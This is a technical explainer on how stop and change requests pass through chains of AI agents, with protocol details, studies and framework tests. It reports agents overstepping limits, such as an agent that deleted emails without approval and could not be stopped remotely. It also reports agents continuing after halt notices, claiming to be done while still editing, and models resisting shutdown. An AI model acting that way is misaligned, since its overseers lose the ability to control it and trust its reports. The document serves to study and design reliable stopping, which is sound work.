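3. **Cancel every child on the record.** The harness sends the requests in parallel and repeats any that get no answer. It keeps running until it has done so, which prevents children from carrying on because their parent left first. Sending in parallel keeps one slow company from delaying the cancel to the others.
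4. **Wait for terminal states, up to a time limit.** This prevents the harness from mistaking an acknowledgement for the end of the work.
5. **Report upward which children are unconfirmed.** This prevents the assistant from telling the person "Stopped" when all it knows is that company B has stopped.

Each agent that delegates has to run the same steps for its own children, and shouldn't report a terminal state until they have ended.

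The harness can't record an A2A task ID before dispatch, because the server creates the ID and doesn't accept one from the client for a new task. It can record the message ID, which the client chooses, and sometimes a context ID, which an agent may accept from the client and must return an error if it can't. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the harness can list its tasks in that context and cancel any it finds. MCP's extension has no request for listing tasks, so after the same failure the harness can't determine whether a child exists and should report it as unconfirmed.

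In the second step, the harness has to check the mark and record the child in a single operation. Otherwise it could check the mark at 0.0 seconds, receive the stop at 0.1, read the list of children at 0.2 and add the new child at 0.3, so the stop would miss that child. A database can prevent this by doing both in one transaction. *Airlock*'s runtime works this way. An agent has to ask a local program on its machine to dispatch a child, and the program checks permissions, logs the event and queues the child in one transaction.

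The third step needs an exception for shared work. If company B has bundled two customers' rooms into one task at company C, cancelling that task because one trip is off would also cancel the other customer's room. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats this case in detail. In its scheme, each piece of work carries a record of the authorities that could justify it. When one is withdrawn, the work may continue only after the system explicitly re-registers it under another that is still valid. Otherwise, the work could keep running on the cancelled customer's authority. A travel agent could apply the same idea more simply by recording which trips each child task serves. It would cancel a child task when no trip needs it, and otherwise ask company C to drop only the cancelled trip's room.

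The time limits in the fourth step have to get shorter from one agent to the next. If the assistant waits 30 seconds for the travel agent and the travel agent waits 30 seconds for the booking agent, the assistant gives up first, just before it would have received the report. If the travel agent waits only 20 seconds, it has 10 seconds left to send a report, even if it can only report that company C didn't answer. `CancelTask` has no field for a time limit. Companies could put one in the request's metadata, but they would have to agree on its name.

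The order in which agents answer matters too. Zhu and Wang describe one provider that reports an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another that reports an empty incoming queue just before that message arrives. Both reports are true, but the work is still active. They propose giving each handoff its own identifier and matching it with a receipt from the other side. For the trip, the booking agent's report that nothing is running counts only if the agent had already stopped handing out work when it made the report.

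### Reporting a child that nobody can confirm

Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts on whether a withdrawn authority can still cause effects: it can't, it can, or the evidence is insufficient ("indeterminate"). A timeout never changes either of the other verdicts to "it can't". For a task that an A2A agent has delegated, they would need evidence linking the task to the stop, a receipt showing that the task has ended or that a fence now blocks it, and an account of any work delegated further. If the remote agent can't list the work it delegated, the verdict stays "indeterminate".

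They tested the logic on 17 scripted cases in which a real worker process raced against a stop. The controller returned "indeterminate" in two cases, one where an endpoint gave no evidence and one where a fence was missing. It reported that the authority was still live in two others, one with unfinished work and one with a message still in transit. All 17 cases came out as the design predicts, which is good evidence that the code matches the design. But the processes ran locally, with inert records in place of payments, and no case involved a live MCP or A2A service.

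In A2A, company B could put its verdict into an artifact on its own task, because status messages may go missing:

```json
{
  "id": "trip-task-31",
  "contextId": "trip-9",
  "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING" },
  "artifacts": [{
    "artifactId": "stop-report",
    "parts": [{
      "data": {
        "stopReceived": "2026-10-07T14:05:00Z",
        "children": [
          { "work": "change seats", "result": "ended" },
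          {
            "work": "book hotel",
            "result": "unconfirmed",
            "lastHeard": "2026-10-07T14:04:40Z",
            "atRisk": "480 EUR"
          }
        ]
      }
    }]
  }]
}
```

A2A doesn't define the field names inside `data`, so companies A and B would have to agree on them. The report doesn't have to name company C, which should ease company B's worry about revealing its suppliers. Once it has the report, the assistant can tell the person that the hotel booking may still go through and suggest calling the card issuer.

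The example leaves the task at `WORKING`, although the travel agent has stopped planning the trip. Setting the task to `CANCELED` would close any stream the assistant has open and make that state permanent, so company B would have no simple way to report five minutes later that the bank took the money. But a task left at `WORKING` could stay open for days because company C has gone out of business. Company B eventually has to give up, and should then end the task with the hotel still listed as unconfirmed.

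The fifth step is more constrained over MCP because a server must not reply to an HTTP call after the client cancels it. A travel agent offered over MCP should therefore run as a task and put the report in the task's status message. Its clients should keep checking the status after they cancel.

### What happens with 14 agents

A small failure rate at each hop adds up quickly when agents delegate to several others. The following figures are illustrative. They assume each hop succeeds or fails independently, and nobody has measured the rates in practice.

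Suppose the assistant opens subtasks with two agents, each of those opens two more, and each of those opens another two. That makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 downstream agents, each one hop from the agent above it. The stop reaches all 14 only if every hop forwards it. If each hop does so independently with probability 0.9, the probability of reaching all 14 is 0.9^14, or about 23%.

The average looks better. An agent three levels down gets the stop only if three hops in a row work, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729:

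| Level | Agents | Chance of reaching each one | Average number reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.81 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.729 | 5.83 |
| All | 14 | | 10.87 |

On average, the stop reaches about 10.9 of the 14 agents. If the success rate per hop rises to 0.99, the chance of reaching all 14 increases to about 87%. For a 99% chance, each hop could fail only about once in 1,400 stops.

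The links near the top matter most. If the link to a first-level agent fails, the stop doesn't reach that agent or the six below it, while a failed link to a bottom-level agent affects only that agent. A company that can check only a few links should start with those to agents that delegate further.

Retrying helps when messages get lost. If a hop fails one time in ten for this reason, and a second attempt is just as likely to work as the first, two attempts raise the success rate from 0.9 to 0.99. Retrying doesn't help if an agent's cancel method is empty. Such failures also aren't independent, since one faulty development kit could break every hop built on it. For the same average failure rate, clustered failures make it more likely that the stop reaches every agent, but also more likely that it misses many at once.

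### How older systems handle it

This problem is older than AI agents. gRPC, an open-source system from Google for calling functions on other machines, passes on cancellations mostly automatically. When a client cancels a call or its deadline passes, the server's code receives a signal. In Java and Go, any calls that code makes as part of the same request inherit the cancellation and the deadline by default, although a Go programmer must pass the request's context to each call. In C++, the programmer has to switch this on. Because clocks on different machines disagree, gRPC sends the time remaining rather than the deadline itself. If a client allows 60 seconds and the first server uses 15 before calling a second, the second gets 45.

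Cancellation in gRPC is still cooperative, since the server's code has to detect the signal. But developers who follow the defaults in Java or Go don't have to write code to forward the cancellation, whereas in A2A someone has to write it for each agent.

Running A2A over gRPC doesn't solve the problem, because gRPC would cancel only the call that carried the message, and the A2A task that the message opened can outlast that call. MCP's C# kit comes closer to gRPC's behaviour. Its methods accept a cancellation signal, and when the signal fires, the kit notifies the server. If a tool's developer passes the tool's incoming signal into the calls it makes, a cancel reaches those calls automatically; otherwise, they keep running.

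Structured concurrency is the strictest approach within a single program. Under it, a block of code can't finish until every job it started has finished, and cancelling the block cancels those jobs. Python's task groups and Kotlin's coroutine scopes both work this way. The rule prevents two of the failures described above, because a parent can't finish before its children or lose track of them.

Trigger.dev, a platform for running background jobs, applies part of the rule across machines. Allam's *Task cancellation propagation* explains that cancelling a parent job used to leave its child jobs running. Trigger.dev now cancels the children and their children too, if the parent was waiting for their results. Children started as "fire and forget" keep running. Allam describes the cascade as best-effort, since a job that is about to finish may finish anyway. Trigger.dev can do this because it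 runs all the jobs and knows which one started which. Neither company A nor company B does both for the Lisbon trip. Waiting is also riskier between companies, since a parent that must wait for every child could wait forever for one at a company whose servers are down, so the fourth step above has a time limit.

Early research on remote procedure calls already used the word "orphan" for work whose caller has gone. Bruce Jay Nelson's 1981 thesis at Carnegie Mellon University describes several ways to deal with orphans. In one, called extermination, the caller writes each call to disk before making it, then reads the log after a crash and kills whatever was still running. The first step of the forwarding procedure uses the same idea. In another, called reincarnation, a restarted caller announces a new, higher epoch number, and other machines then kill any work they hold for it from earlier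 epochs. A third gives each call a fixed time and makes it ask for more, as a lease does.

A known weakness of extermination is that an orphan can make calls of its own, and the restarted caller has no log of them. Agents have the same problem. Company B would have no record of the booking agent's children at a fourth company, so it could cancel them only through the booking agent.

Reincarnation doesn't need a list of children, so it is attractive for long chains. In Zhu and Wang's similar design, a stop raises an epoch number, and anything still relying on the old number loses its authority. But every company has to receive the new number and refuse the old one, and neither MCP nor A2A defines a field for the number.

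### Passing on a change

The A2A passages on follow-up messages don't require an agent to pass a change to the agents below it. An agent that does so must first decide which of them the change affects. If the trip moves from Lisbon to Porto on the same dates, company B has to replace the flights and the hotel but can keep an airport parking space.

The record from the first step of the procedure helps here if it includes what each child was asked to do. With only a list of IDs, company B could cancel everything and start again, but it couldn't pick out the hotel task. If the record includes the city and dates, the harness can find every child whose task mentions Lisbon without relying on the model to remember them all. The model still has to write the new instructions. Company B can then report on each child, listing the hotel as "still Lisbon" until company C confirms a room in Porto.

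A stop can also arrive before a change that was sent earlier, because the two travel down the chain as separate requests. Suppose the person writes "make it Porto" and a moment later "forget it, stop everything", and the stop reaches company B first. If company B has already ended the task when the change arrives, the change has no effect, because under A2A a task in a terminal state can't accept messages. But if company B is still waiting for its children, the task is at `WORKING`, and the travel agent may accept the change and open a new hotel task in Porto. The mark that blocks new children should therefore block new instructions too.

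A harness can also make the opposite mistake. If it handles a change by cancelling and reissuing tasks, it may mark the whole trip as stopping and then refuse to open the hotel task in Porto. To avoid this, it can mark the individual child as stopping during a change, and mark the whole trip only when the person asks to stop.

### Nobody appears to have tested it between vendors

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a stop sent to one vendor's live agent reaches another vendor's. The nearest studies each cover only part of this question. Zhu and Wang ran local processes. Predoaia and colleagues built one system over both MCP and A2A. Their requirements for comparing the two protocols include discovery, asynchronous communication, observability and access control, but not cancellation.

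*Airlock* compared the stopping controls built into A2A and LangGraph on its own test workflows. The controls either contained at most a third of the faults or kept at most 16% of the unaffected work without redoing it. But the comparison partly measured whether a control reached agents that had only read a faulty output. A forwarded stop would miss those agents even if every hop worked, because it follows the line of delegation, which doesn't include them. The results therefore don't show how often a hop in the 14-agent example would pass on a stop.

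A company could measure that rate for its own chain without spending money. It would have the last agent add a line every ten seconds to a log that the company controls, send a stop from the top of the chain at a random moment, and compare the last line in the log with what each agent reported. It should repeat the test while the middle agent is restarting and again just as that agent is opening a new task, when a stop is most likely to get lost. Twenty runs would be too few, because a hop that fails one time in ten has a 12% chance of passing all 20. It has almost no chance of passing 100.

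## Whether a model obeys a stop or a change it reads

In the forwarding procedure above, harnesses send cancel requests and do not open new tasks, whatever their models produce. In a less carefully built chain, the person types "stop everything", and the travel agent's model writes "Please stop the hotel booking" to company C. The booking agent's model reads that message as part of its conversation, and the booking stops only if the model acts on it. Several experiments have tested how often models stop when told to, and how well they follow a change of instructions.

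### A stop the harness enforces and a stop the model reads

A harness enforces a stop by ending its own loop. Adding a stop order to the conversation is only a request, because the model may respond with a closing message or another tool call, which the harness runs as usual.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to halt AI agents, makes the same distinction. Even a firmly worded instruction is "only another consideration the model weighs", while the program around the model is conventional software that someone can stop by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. The paper also reviews experiments in which models resisted shutdown.

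In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, told an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and wait for her approval. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the inbox was so large that the program compacted the conversation, shortening the earlier text to make room, and her instruction was lost. The agent then trashed and archived hundreds of e-mails. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it until she "killed all the processes on the host". OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that her repeated attempts to stop it remotely had failed.

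We can't tell from one incident why those attempts failed. The model may have read her messages and carried on, or the harness may have held them until a run of tool calls finished. Either way, her original instruction and later messages were text, while the stop that worked acted on the program.

### Telling an agent to halt during a server check

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* has the most direct test of a requested stop. Its agents were checking a server, collecting figures such as disk use and memory, when they received a notice to issue no further commands and report what they had done so far. The notice came either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

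The first version used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A later version used the same set-up, with the notice in the command's output, to compare GPT-4o-mini with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Models | Where the notice appeared | Runs | Stopped | Mentioned the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | command output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | message | 20 | 0 | 20 |
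| GPT-4o-mini, later version | command output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, later version | command output | 20 | 16 | 19 |

In the first version, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands after the halt, roughly the rest of the check. When the notice came as a message, they typically finished the commands, wrote their summary and only then mentioned that somebody had asked them to stop. Gemini's 16 stops were probably responses to the halt, because it completed the whole check in all ten runs that had no halt.

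The two OpenAI models may have missed the notice in the command output because they were reading that output for figures. A model also has good reason to ignore instructions it finds there, because anyone who can write to a web page or a file can plant one. If an agent obeyed every "stop now" in a hotel's web page, the hotel's competitors could stop it. The paper accepts that a malicious server could use its notice this way. That reason doesn't apply to the 20 runs in which the notice came as a message and the agents mentioned it.

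The same models were more willing to obey before they had started. In a companion experiment, a login notice barred automated agents from the server, and GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 15 of 20. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the paper's explanation that a model already committed to a task tends to finish it. In a smaller version of the login test, GPT-4o withdrew in all five runs when it was given only the task, but proceeded in four of five when its instructions also stated that the server's owner had authorised the check. Similarly, a booking agent that has read "the customer has approved this payment" may give less weight to a later stop.

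These are small experiments by one author, Thamilvendhan Munirathinam, on one server. With 20 runs, Gemini's 80% is compatible with a true rate from 56% to 94%, and zero stops is compatible with a rate as high as 17%. The task had only about four steps. The scoring also doesn't distinguish an agent that runs two more harmless commands before reporting back from one that disregards the halt. The distinction would matter less in a hotel booking, where one of those two steps could be the payment.

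Munirathinam then built the stop into the harness. An interceptor, a small piece of code in the agent's loop, scanned every tool result for the notice's fixed opening line and ended the loop when that line appeared. On a simulated task with six models, the interceptor stopped all 120 runs before another tool call. Without it, the agents stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%) and took 195 further actions in total. The interceptor never fired in the 60 runs that contained no halt.

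The 120 out of 120 result only checks that the code works, because a loop that ends whenever it finds the line will always stop when the line is there. The 23% is an average over very different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, while the other five models stopped in 8 of 100 combined, and none in more than 5 of 20. One of those five was Claude Sonnet 5, the only 2026 model in the halt experiments. It had only 20 runs on a simulated task, but its result gives no sign that newer models have solved the problem.

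The interceptor also responds to text in a tool result without checking who put it there, so a hostile website could stop the agent by including the line. The simulated task didn't test this. An authenticated cancel request avoids the problem because the server can check who sent it.

### Models that report being finished and carry on

Two studies of coding agents cover newer models. Neither involves a person's order to stop, so they bear on the question only indirectly.

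In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), a user kept asking an agent to improve its code. The agents sometimes replied that the code needed no more changes and then changed it in the same turn. On a benchmark of algorithm problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 36.0% of the turns in which it made that claim, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 24.3%. On a set of Java homework exercises, Opus 4.8 did it in 71.7% of such turns. The repeated requests put the agents under pressure to make edits, but a harness that took the claim as evidence that the agent had stopped editing would still often have been wrong.

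In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), agents fixing software faults were told to submit their work as soon as the fix worked and the relevant tests passed. This instruction cut the cost of the runs by only 8.4%, while a rule that ended runs from outside saved a further 36%. When asked at the first passing test whether they would submit now, the agents said yes in 6–7% of 439 cases and mostly ignored the question and issued their next command. Continuing was sometimes justified, because in 28–39% of the cases where the agent continued, its fix would not yet have passed the hidden tests. Thorough checking is useful, but it makes a stop less reliable when the stop depends on the agent's agreement.

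### Changing the request during a web task

A harness can enforce a stop without the model's help, but it can't enforce most changes, because the model has to work out what "Porto instead of Lisbon" means for the remaining steps. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a test of this called InterruptBench. It covers three kinds of interruption:

- **Addition:** the user supplies a detail that was missing from the request, such as the starting point of a route.
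- **Revision:** the user corrects a mistake, such as a wrong date.
- **Retraction:** the user drops a condition, such as an unnecessary filter on a product search.

The researchers started from 165 existing tasks on copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, the shop's management system and a map. A language model split each task into an opening request and a later message that together meant the same as the original, so the researchers could reuse the original answers for scoring. An agent that missed the later message should get a different answer, and the researchers reviewed all the messages by hand. The message arrived 60% of the way through the agent's run on the opening request alone.

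These are the shares of tasks that ended in success, worked out from the paper's counts:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

The updates clearly helped, since Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 2% of the revision tasks when it never received the correction. But Zou and colleagues didn't report how often the agents succeeded when they had the whole request from the start. Some of the 46% of revision tasks that Opus failed with the correction may have been too hard for it anyway, so we can't tell from the table how much of the failure came from the interruption.

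In one of their examples, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university in Pittsburgh when the user added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the message with a reply such as "Understood, starting from Randyland" and still leave the old address in the "From" field, so its answer described the wrong journey. In the successful run, the agent changed the field, recalculated both routes and then answered.

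After an addition, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, but Haiku 4.5 produced about 1,700 more tokens (the units of text a model generates), compared with 670 for Sonnet and 140 for Opus. Some of Haiku's extra text was wasted, since it used about 2,600 extra tokens in the tasks it failed both with and without the update. Revisions and retractions often made runs shorter, probably because an agent working from a wrong or overly strict request keeps taking actions in a search that can't succeed. Opus took 4.4 fewer actions after a revision and 8.1 fewer after a retraction.

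Timing affected the models differently. Opus succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell from 30% to 24%. The paper reports a steeper fall for Haiku, but Haiku's figures are identical to DeepSeek's at three of the four positions, which suggests a copying error.

The interruptions in InterruptBench don't invalidate what the agent has already done. A travel agent faces a harder problem when a user reschedules a trip after it has bought the flights, because it also has to decide what to do about the tickets.

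InterruptBench used models from 2025. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer ones on 181 web tasks whose requirements changed when the agent reached a particular stage, such as seeing its first search results. Some changes replaced a condition, while others applied only in certain circumstances, such as allowing overnight flights if daytime ones cost over $150 more. The agents responded appropriately just after a change 67–69% of the time, but met every requirement in only 28% (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 43% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 36.5%. Tasks had about seven requirements on average, so some agents would have missed one even without a change. The scoring also relied on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had the highest success rate of the five, so small differences between the models deserve little weight.

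Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting the instructions after a change, while keeping the browser in its current state, improved both quality and efficiency, and that resetting the browser made results worse. This is the most useful result for a chain of agents, and it supports restating the whole request after a change, as long as the new task also receives the old task's useful results, such as hotels already found that still fit.

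Other tests show a similar gap between following a change and finishing the job. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a test on desktop software, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 did best when the user gave a specific correction and worse when an interruption forced them to replan. They also rarely asked for missing information. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), a voice agent test, Gemini 3.8 Live followed 70% of changed requests but had a result completion rate of 15%, partly because it lost track of results it still had to report. A travel agent with the same fault could rebook the flights for Porto but fail to report that the hotel was still unpaid.

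### Changes that arrive while a model is reasoning

Many models write a long passage of intermediate reasoning before they answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, a study that first appeared in October 2025, interrupted that passage. They let a model reason about a maths or programming problem, cut the reasoning at a point between 10% and 90% of its usual length, inserted some text and let the model continue. The main results cover three open-weight models, which anybody can download and run: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. Each kind of interruption produced its own failure:

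1. **Ending the reasoning.** The software closed the reasoning section and made the model answer. On hard problems, early cuts produced answers up to ten times their normal length, because the model went on reasoning inside the answer, sometimes in the comments of its code.
2. **Asking for a faster answer.** On harder problems, models sometimes gave up reasoning almost at once, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. When the request came 30% of the way through competition maths problems, GPT-OSS-20B did this in about 30% of runs.
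3. **Changing the problem.** Accuracy fell by up to 60%, most sharply when the change came late. Models often doubted the correction and went on solving the original problem, even though their instructions had warned them to expect updates. Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after a change to this doubt.

The third problem shrank when the correction was followed by a few sentences, written as though by the model, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of maths problems but only narrowed it on competition maths and programming. The same sentences would make a forged change look just as genuine, so a harness should add them only after checking who sent the message.

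These models had no tools and took no actions, so the study covers only one step of an agent's work. Its method also requires access to the model's reasoning, which providers of commercial models generally don't allow. A harness that uses such a model has to wait for the output or abandon the request and send a new one. The researchers imitated the method with GPT-5.4-Mini by having it write its reasoning as part of its answer. They saw the same three failures, but caution that this doesn't measure how the model normally reasons. The first result matters most for a stop, because telling a model to end its reasoning may only move the reasoning elsewhere, whereas a harness that ends the request also stops the text.

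### Passing a stop down the chain as a sentence

Suppose the person cancels the Lisbon trip, and company B's harness gives the stop to the travel agent's model as a message and leaves the rest to it. For the stop to reach the hotel booking, four things have to go right:

1. The travel agent's model has to send company C a message before it does anything else.
2. The message has to be clear. "The customer no longer needs the hotel" could be a stop, or a comment about a booking that is already complete.
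3. Company C's harness has to show the message to the booking agent's model before the next tool call. A harness that saves new messages until the current work ends will deliver the stop after the payment.
4. The booking agent's model has to stop.

If the first and last steps each succeeded 80% of the time, independently, and the other two never failed, the booking would stop in 64% of cases. The 80% is how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best performer in the server check, stopped its own commands. The experiments don't measure how reliably a model passes a stop on, so the rate for a real chain could be much higher or lower.

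In A2A, a message that leaves out the task ID opens a new task. If a stop request leaves it out, the booking agent may answer "Understood, I've stopped" on the new task, mark that task `COMPLETED` and go on booking the hotel under the old one.

`CancelTask` avoids the second and fourth steps, because it names one task and goes to code that the agent's developer wrote for ending work. If company B's harness sends it, the first step no longer depends on a model either. The code may be faulty or empty, as some published examples are, but a developer can find that with a test and fix it, whereas a model that obeys 80% of the time may pass the same test and fail the next day.

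The travel agent's model also has to interpret what comes back. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 tasks in which a main agent kept working while its helpers' results arrived one at a time. It scored whether the agent changed what a result required, left valid work alone, avoided forbidden side effects and repeated the necessary checks. Nine models scored between 19.2 and 45.1 out of 100, and they averaged 8.6 for duplicate reports and 12.2 for a helper's failure. Telling three of the models to rebuild their plan after every result raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. The low score for failures is another reason for company B's harness to block new tasks after a stop, since a model may mistake the cancelled hotel task for a supplier's failure and book another room.

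Some stops have to be written in a message. `CancelTask` can't cancel the hotel but keep the airport parking if one task covers both, and some agents refuse cancel requests altogether. In those cases, the travel agent should name the task, send the stop in a separate message and restate what should continue.

A harness can also combine the two methods. When company C receives a cancel request, its harness can block the payment and booking tools first and then ask the model to summarise what it has done. The harness refuses the call if the model still tries to book a room. If the model writes the summary, the person gets a useful account of the unfinished work. The summary can still be wrong, so the harness should use its own log of tool calls to report any charges.

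## Actions that still take effect after a stop

When company C's harness blocks the payment tool, it prevents the next charge. A charge the tool has already started can still go through, because the harness usually stops waiting for the tool's code while the code keeps running.

### Tools that keep running in a thread

Many Python agent frameworks, such as AgentScope, use asyncio's cancellation, which normally stops a tool written for asyncio at the next point where it waits. However, many tools use blocking libraries, which hold up the whole program until they finish. To avoid this, frameworks run a blocking tool in a worker thread, a second line of execution inside the same program, and wait for its result.

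Python has no safe way to end a thread from outside. A cancellation ends the job that was waiting for the thread, but the thread continues. This short program shows the effect, with a three-second pause in place of the bank:

```python
import asyncio, time

def charge_card():
    time.sleep(3)
    print("Charged 480 euros")

async def main():
    job = asyncio.create_task(asyncio.to_thread(charge_card))
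    await asyncio.sleep(1)
    job.cancel()
    try:
        await job
    except asyncio.CancelledError:
        print("Run cancelled")

asyncio.run(main())
```

After one second it prints "Run cancelled", and two seconds later it prints "Charged 480 euros".

A tool's developer can reduce the problem by having the code check for a cancellation just before each outside effect. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a platform for running agents, tested this with a program that wrote one record at each of 12 stages. The client cancelled after the third record. In the 12 runs where the program checked before every record, it always stopped after the third. In the 12 runs where it never checked, it wrote all 12 records, eight or nine of them after the cancel request had returned. All 24 tasks ended with the status "cancelled" and the platform charged nothing for any of them, so the client could not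 tell from the status or the bill which runs had finished the work.

A harness can also run the tool as a separate process, which the operating system can end at any moment. *Airlock* surveyed the controls in seven frameworks and protocols and found that killing a process was the only way to force running work to stop. Killing the process still doesn't recall a payment request that has already left the machine.

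### Timeouts that end only the waiting

A timeout can fail in the same way. If the program above gave `charge_card` a limit of two seconds, asyncio would report a timeout after two seconds, but the charge would still go through at three.

Treating a timeout as a failed booking can do more harm than a failed cancellation. The person still wants the hotel, so the model may try again, as it might after an interrupted payment, and the card is charged 960 euros for one room. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an error from a web request likewise doesn't prove that nothing happened. It adds that a caller's own record of its requests isn't enough to make another company's tool recognise repeats. The booking agent should treat a timeout as an unknown outcome until it has looked up the charge.

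### Six frameworks tested without a model

Khan set out to measure whether the stop controls in agent frameworks do what their names imply. The study, from July 2026, defines a true stop with four rules, each covering one control:

1. **Approval:** while a run is paused for a person's decision, none of its gated effects happens.
2. **Rejection:** an effect that the person rejects never happens.
3. **Resumption:** when a run resumes, each effect still happens at most once.
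4. **Cancellation or timeout:** once the caller has seen the stop, no further effect of the run happens.

The frameworks don't formally guarantee any of this, but Khan argues that their names, documentation and usual advice lead operators to expect it. Khan lets the maintainers decide whether a given gap is a bug.

The tests were small workflows that used ordinary functions in place of the model. Each tool wrote a line to a log at the point where a real tool could no longer undo its action. Khan defined a violation in advance as a log line that appeared after the caller had seen the run cancelled or, for a timeout, after the caller had received the timeout error.

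These were the results:

| Framework | Cancel, tool in a worker thread | Cancel, asynchronous tool | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | effect still happened | stopped | effect still happened |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | effect still happened | no result | stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (core 1.10.0) | effect still happened | stopped | effect still happened |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | effect still happened | stopped | asynchronous tools stopped; blocking tools can't have a timeout |
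| CrewAI 1.15.1 | effect still happened | no result | effect happened, and the error came only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | doesn't apply | effect still happened | effect still happened |

All five Python frameworks failed to stop a tool running in a thread, but the three that Khan tested with asynchronous tools stopped them. LangGraph.js failed even with asynchronous code. It acknowledged the cancellation, but the promise (JavaScript's object for work that will finish later) kept running because JavaScript has no way to interrupt one. A developer could break a working stop by switching to a blocking library or moving the agent from Python to JavaScript, without changing the code that handles cancellation.

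The frameworks differed more on timeouts. These versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program. The OpenAI kit raises an error if a developer tries to attach its timeout to a blocking tool. That is probably the best of these designs for blocking tools, since the developer discovers the problem while building the agent. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and then received an error for an action that had succeeded.

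Khan's results were the same in at least three environments. They show what each framework allows in one small workflow but don't measure how often a stop fails in use. The frameworks also change quickly, so *Airlock* checked the documentation and code of later releases. It found little improvement in the OpenAI kit, where version 0.24.0 still lets blocking tools keep running after a stop. It notes that LangGraph 1.2.16 stops the run's worker, though a tool call may already have started.

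### Approval pauses and public incidents

A model can ask for several actions in one step, such as a refund that needs approval and a message that doesn't. In the study, the frameworks with an approval control paused only the action that needed approval, so the other one could take effect while the person was still deciding. This happened 215 times in 1,200 runs with four live models on LangGraph, every time a model put both actions in the same step.

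Nobody cancelled anything in those runs, so 215 in 1,200 is not a rate of failed cancellations. Khan also chose three tasks that tend to produce this combination. In an existing benchmark of customer-service conversations, 71 steps contained an action needing approval, and none of them also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o sometimes requested two consequential actions together, however.

For evidence from real use, Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 direct incidents. They came from three trackers, and LangGraph's had the most. Five incidents involved parallel steps and pauses, six involved repeated work after a resume, and two involved cancellation. In one cancellation incident, part of a LangGraph workflow didn't stop when it received the cancellation error. In the other, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. LlamaIndex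 had passed Khan's timeout test, so passing that test doesn't guarantee that every handler a developer writes will stop. The 13 reports are a minimum, since people rarely report effects they never noticed.

### How Temporal compares

Developers who need reliable long-running work often use a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a restarted workflow doesn't repeat it. Khan ran the same tests on one of these, Temporal, with server version 1.31.2 and version 1.30.0 of its Python kit. The results were mixed:

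- **Resumption:** Temporal passed. After a forced restart, a payment recorded before the restart did not happen again.
- **Approval:** another action in the same step still ran during the pause.
- **Cancellation:** a blocking tool still took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. The same tool stopped if it regularly sent Temporal a heartbeat, a signal that it was still alive, because Temporal delivers cancellations in its replies to heartbeats.
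- **Timeout:** a tool that overran its deadline still took effect after the caller had received the timeout.

Temporal's documentation describes its cancellations and timeouts this way, so Khan does not count it as a broken promise. A company that moved its booking agent to Temporal would fix the double charge after a restart, but its developers would still have to add heartbeats to every slow tool.

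### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, called SoundGate, leaves the frameworks as they are. It is a separate program that every outside effect has to pass. Before a tool charges a card, it sends the gate the ID of the run, a key that identifies this particular charge, and whether the charge needs approval. The tool goes ahead only if the gate answers "release". The gate makes its checks in this order:

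1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released an effect with the same run and key, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds it until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the effect.

When a harness cancels a run, the gate records the cancellation and drops any effects it was holding for that run. A leftover thread can keep computing, but the gate blocks any attempt it makes to charge the card. This is the fence from the start of the Lisbon example, placed outside the agent's program.

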